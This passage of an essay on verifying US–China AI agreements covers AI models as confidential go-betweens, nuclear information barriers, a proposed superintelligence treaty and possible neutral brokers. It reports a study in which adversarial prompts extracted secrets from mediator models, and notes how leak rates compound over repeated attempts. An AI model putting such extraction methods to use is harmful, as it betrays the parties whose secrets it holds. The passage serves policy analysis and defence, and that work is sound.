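The technical devices can't monitor a data centre that inspectors don't know about. A developer may also find a better training method that uses too little computing power for a power meter to detect.

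### An AI model as a confidential go-between

Inspectors would get access more easily if no person had to see what they were checking. Shumailov and colleagues propose using an AI model as the trusted third party. The two sides agree on a model, its instructions, and the permitted inputs and outputs. Each side then enters its secret, the model returns one of the permitted outputs, and the system erases everything else.

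In the simplest example, two people want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. Each enters a number, and the system may output only "first" or "second". Ordinary cryptography already does this well. An AI mediator becomes useful when the inputs are documents, code or plans that nobody can reduce to a formula. Two research groups could submit lists of their projects and learn only whether they were competing, or a regulator could learn only whether a company stored customers' data unsafely.

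Shumailov and colleagues set three conditions. The model must retain nothing between uses. The sides must be able to verify that information flows only along the agreed path. The model must also be trustworthy and capable enough for the task. They imagine an extreme version in which an open model is built into a chip. The sides X-ray the chip to compare it with its blueprints, put it in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and allow it to output only a number from 1 to 10.

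Rival AI developers could use such a system to look for an agreement. One might tell the system that it would limit training for six months if its rival admitted inspectors, and the other that it would admit inspectors if medical research were exempt. The system would then return a deal that met both developers' conditions, or report that it had found none. If several developers took part and the search failed, none would know whose conditions had prevented a deal. With only two, each could infer that the other's conditions conflicted with its own.

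The developers would still have an incentive to exaggerate what they needed, just as they would with a human mediator. If they loaded their actual models instead of descriptions, the system could test both and report only whether the gap exceeded three months, like the hypothetical evaluator in the previous section. But a developer could load an older model instead of its best one.

A separate proposal would let a developer prove that it had a valuable secret. An inventor who describes an idea to a buyer may lose it, but the buyer won't pay without seeing it. In *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025), each side sends an AI agent into secure hardware, where the buyer's agent can examine the invention. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) explains that if the agents reach a deal, the hardware releases the invention and the payment commitment in a single transaction,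 and that otherwise the buyer learns nothing. A leading AI developer could similarly let a rival's agent confirm that its secret training method was real before the two agreed on limits. Japan had no safe way to do this with its war plans in 1904.

Stephenson and colleagues found that secure hardware fully protects a secret only up to a certain value. Above that value, the inventor does better to disclose only part of the secret. A method that gives one developer a lead over all the others could be worth billions of dollars, so a rival could spend a great deal on breaking the hardware. Stephenson and colleagues also found that spending caps and minimum acceptable prices preserve most of the benefit when agents make mistakes.

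Duddu and He built a working version of the confidential go-between in September 2026. In one set of tests, questioners used adversarial prompts to extract sensitive details from a document. Two of the three models revealed them every time, and the third did so 59% of the time. After extra training, and with a second AI model screening every answer, the rate fell to between 1% and 3%. The screening raised the time per answer from 2 or 3 seconds to about 11, or about 40 if the system had to rewrite the answer. Cryptographic methods that Duddu and He cite take several minutes per token.

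A 3% leak rate is serious if a rival can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently, 50 attempts would extract the secret 78% of the time. Restricting the output to "yes" or "no" limits the damage from each question, but ten well-chosen questions can still distinguish between 1,024 possibilities, so the sides would need to limit the number of questions. A system that keeps no records cannot count how often someone has used it, so the sides would have to enforce the limit another way, such as by guarding the machine jointly and destroying it afterwards.

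The guarantee is also weaker than a mathematical proof, because nobody can prove that a language model will judge correctly. When Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check solutions to a map-colouring puzzle, it was right only 35% of the time. Current models are far more capable, but the sides would still have to rely on testing to judge their reliability. Attacks on the hardware can also extract information from a machine's timing or power consumption, but Duddu and He left these outside the scope of their work.

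| Method | What it establishes | What the sides must trust | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Which program a particular chip is running | The chip maker and the physical security of the machine | Other chips, and false data entered into the program |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That a committed model produced an answer | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof | Other models, and whether the committed model is safe |
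| Compute accounting | That declared work explains a data centre's use of its chips, within a margin | The sensors and the cluster that repeats samples | Hidden data centres, and advances that need little computing |
| AI go-between | An agreed answer drawn from both sides' secrets | The hardware, and the model's judgement and discretion | False inputs, and leaks through timing or power use |

### What nuclear inspectors learned

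Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. To confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead, they need to measure its radiation, but detailed measurements would reveal the warhead's design. The usual solution is an *information barrier*, a closed box containing a detector and a simple computer. The computer compares the measurements with agreed thresholds and shows inspectors only a green or red light.

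Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on the Trilateral Initiative, which aimed to let the IAEA confirm that plutonium from dismantled weapons stayed out of new ones. Their equipment was meant to check whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed amount. They demonstrated prototypes and drafted a model agreement, but neither government brought it into force.

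The United Kingdom and Norway began a joint project in 2007 to find out whether a country without nuclear weapons could help verify disarmament without learning how to build a bomb. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles. Norway played the nuclear-armed state, and British inspectors represented a country without nuclear weapons. The inspectors followed a mock weapon containing radioactive cobalt through a simulated dismantlement. The two countries also built an information barrier together.

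Much of the difficulty is getting both sides to trust the box. The host worries that it contains a hidden transmitter, and the inspectors worry that it always shows green. One solution is to design a simple box jointly and build several copies. The inspectors then choose at random which copy to use and which to take apart. AI inspectors could check network taps and sensors in the same way. This would be much harder with an advanced AI chip, which has billions of transistors and can be made by only a few factories.

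In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to verify a warhead without a computer that stores secret information about it. The host would preload a set of detectors with the inverse of a genuine warhead's radiation pattern. If the inspected object matched, the two patterns would add up to a uniform result that revealed nothing about the design. Laboratory tests on non-nuclear objects have since shown that the principle works.

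No arms-control treaty has yet used an information barrier to confirm a warhead, so the precedent shows that rivals can design a confidential inspection together, but not that they will use it. Warheads are also easier to inspect than AI models. A few physical properties identify a warhead and barely change for decades, but no similarly short list can establish whether a model is dangerous. A clean inspection of one data centre also can't rule out a secret one, just as confirming one warhead can't rule out others elsewhere.

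### A proposed treaty on superintelligence

Several researchers have drafted agreements that combine these methods. In 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* set out a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, using principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The most detailed design since then comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that might last for decades, which goes much further than pacing.

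The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council that could later admit other states. It would restrict training according to the total number of calculations in a run:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring by the coalition |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two openly available models from 2025, used about four and five times the upper limit, respectively, but existing models could stay in use.

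To enforce the limits, the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners used them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would have continuous physical access until engineers developed tamper-resistant checks built into the chips.

A rough calculation shows why the limit on unmonitored chips is so low. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, sixteen chips would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. A hidden data centre with 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ in little more than a day, so finding such a site matters much more than measuring the known ones precisely.

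Better algorithms would weaken the limits over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, a training run at the limit would produce a model that originally needed 27 times as much computing. Progress can also come suddenly. They cite another estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of about seven. The agreement would therefore also ban research aimed at superintelligence, and verify the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Scher and colleagues believe such a ban is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The small number of skilled people may matter less once AI systems can do the research.

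The design has no neutral mediator. It leaves room for a technical body, but gives special weight to independent verification by the United States and China themselves. One advantage is that neither country has to take an outsider's word, as with the joint inspections of grain ships in the Black Sea. The design also brings each rival's inspectors into regular contact with the other's most sensitive facilities. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak secrets, that states could abuse the monitoring, and that the United States would give up its lead.

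Verification also cannot stop a state from openly leaving the agreement. The chips would still exist, and a state with 100,000 of them could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit, in under 12 days, which is how long its rivals would have to respond. The agreement provides for diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, and if necessary other action to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips, which would give other states years of warning, but decided to keep them to preserve the safe uses of existing AI.

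### Where the United States and China stand

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Talks picked up again in September 2026. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system of alerts about AI incidents, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The proposal left out American export controls on chips. This made it easier to accept, but excluded any easing of those controls, which is probably the concession China would value most in return for limits on its own AI.

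Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The governments scheduled the next exchange for November.

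According to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), Donald Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi Jinping said that the technology must develop under human control. These statements are weak evidence of what either government would accept, because a government that is behind in AI has reason to favour restraint and one that is ahead has reason to play down the risk.

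A hotline can prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a crisis. If an AI agent in one country attacks computers in the other, a quick call may persuade the victim's government that nobody ordered the attack. The hotline helps the two governments communicate, as a facilitator would, but it involves no third party and does not verify what they say. A government will also hesitate to report an incident that exposes a weakness in its systems. It is most likely to call when the other side would find out anyway, or when it needs help.

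Regular contact could make such calls more believable. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two countries need a habit of talking before an emergency occurs. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) report that experts see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite rivalry and accusations of AI theft.

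### Who could act as a neutral broker

A broker that does more than relay messages needs access to each side's information, the technical skill to understand it, and both sides' consent, and no existing candidate has all three.

**United Nations bodies.** The General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in 2025, but the panel reviews published research and has no right to inspect anything. The IAEA's inspectors are experienced, but not in AI, and governments gave the agency access only through agreements they negotiated themselves. China favours a central role for the UN, but in September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies.

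**Singapore** has close relations with both the United States and China, and hosted the 2018 summit between Trump and Kim Jong Un. In 2025 it brought together researchers from both countries and elsewhere, who agreed on priorities for AI safety research. It also has an AI safety institute. But its role in the chip trade could cause friction. In 2025 its prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips.

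**Switzerland** has represented American interests in Iran since 1980, and hosted the 2024 AI talks and a round of US–China trade talks in 2025. Three of the people who worked on Anthropic's FlashProve are at the Swiss university EPFL, so the country has relevant expertise, though China might see the connection to Anthropic as a bias. Russia also disputes Switzerland's neutrality because the Swiss adopted European sanctions against it in 2022.

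**Scientists' dialogues.** Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading researchers from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in 2024 they proposed red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. These researchers have the skill to design an agreement, but no official access to secret models and no authority to commit a government. The Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957, had the same limits but still helped prepare the way for the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests.

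These strengths complement one another. Scientists could work out what to measure, a neutral state could provide a guarded building, and engineers from both countries could build the equipment together and inspect each other's work. Neither government would have to accept an outsider's judgement about its rival. This arrangement would also fit Kydd's finding that the right level of bias in a mediator depends on the message, since each side could rely on its own experts to interpret the same result.

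A neutral mediator would still be useful for hearing what each government could accept. The mediator would need discretion and political judgement, which Singapore or Switzerland could probably provide, more than access to data centres. But Fey and Ramsay showed that a mediator who knows only what the two sides say adds nothing when each side is unsure of the other's resolve.

### Is arms control for AI out of reach?

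There is a strong case that a verified agreement to limit AI is not feasible, at least for now. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for the agreement they propose does not exist. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states will be able to defeat the technical checks until research advances. In September, the two governments agreed to exchange views and report incidents, but set no limits on AI. During the Cold War, the superpowers opened their hotline in 1963 but did not sign their first agreement to limit strategic weapons until 1972. They verified it with their own satellites, which can count missile silos but cannot show what a data centre is computing.

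Technical readiness may be less of an obstacle than this suggests. David (in Somerville) argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let the data centres reopen. On this view, two governments that were frightened enough could already enforce a crude halt, at enormous cost to their economies. Verification research would lower that cost and make governments more willing to sign.

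A serious accident could change the politics quickly. Baker and colleagues see the responses to the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as signs that threats on that scale can lead even rivals to cooperate closely and fairly quickly. But governments can use only the tools that exist when the accident happens, and researchers at the *AViD Workshop 2026* were still discussing how to make several of these methods work in practice.

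The sceptics are therefore right about a verified limit on training in the near future, but that is no reason to delay preparing for one. States could test network taps and sensors in a few data centres that hold nothing secret, share methods for investigating incidents, and start recording where new chips go. These steps require little trust. Recording chips is the most urgent, because inspectors may later have to find every chip sold without a record, and better algorithms keep reducing the number of hidden chips a violator would need.
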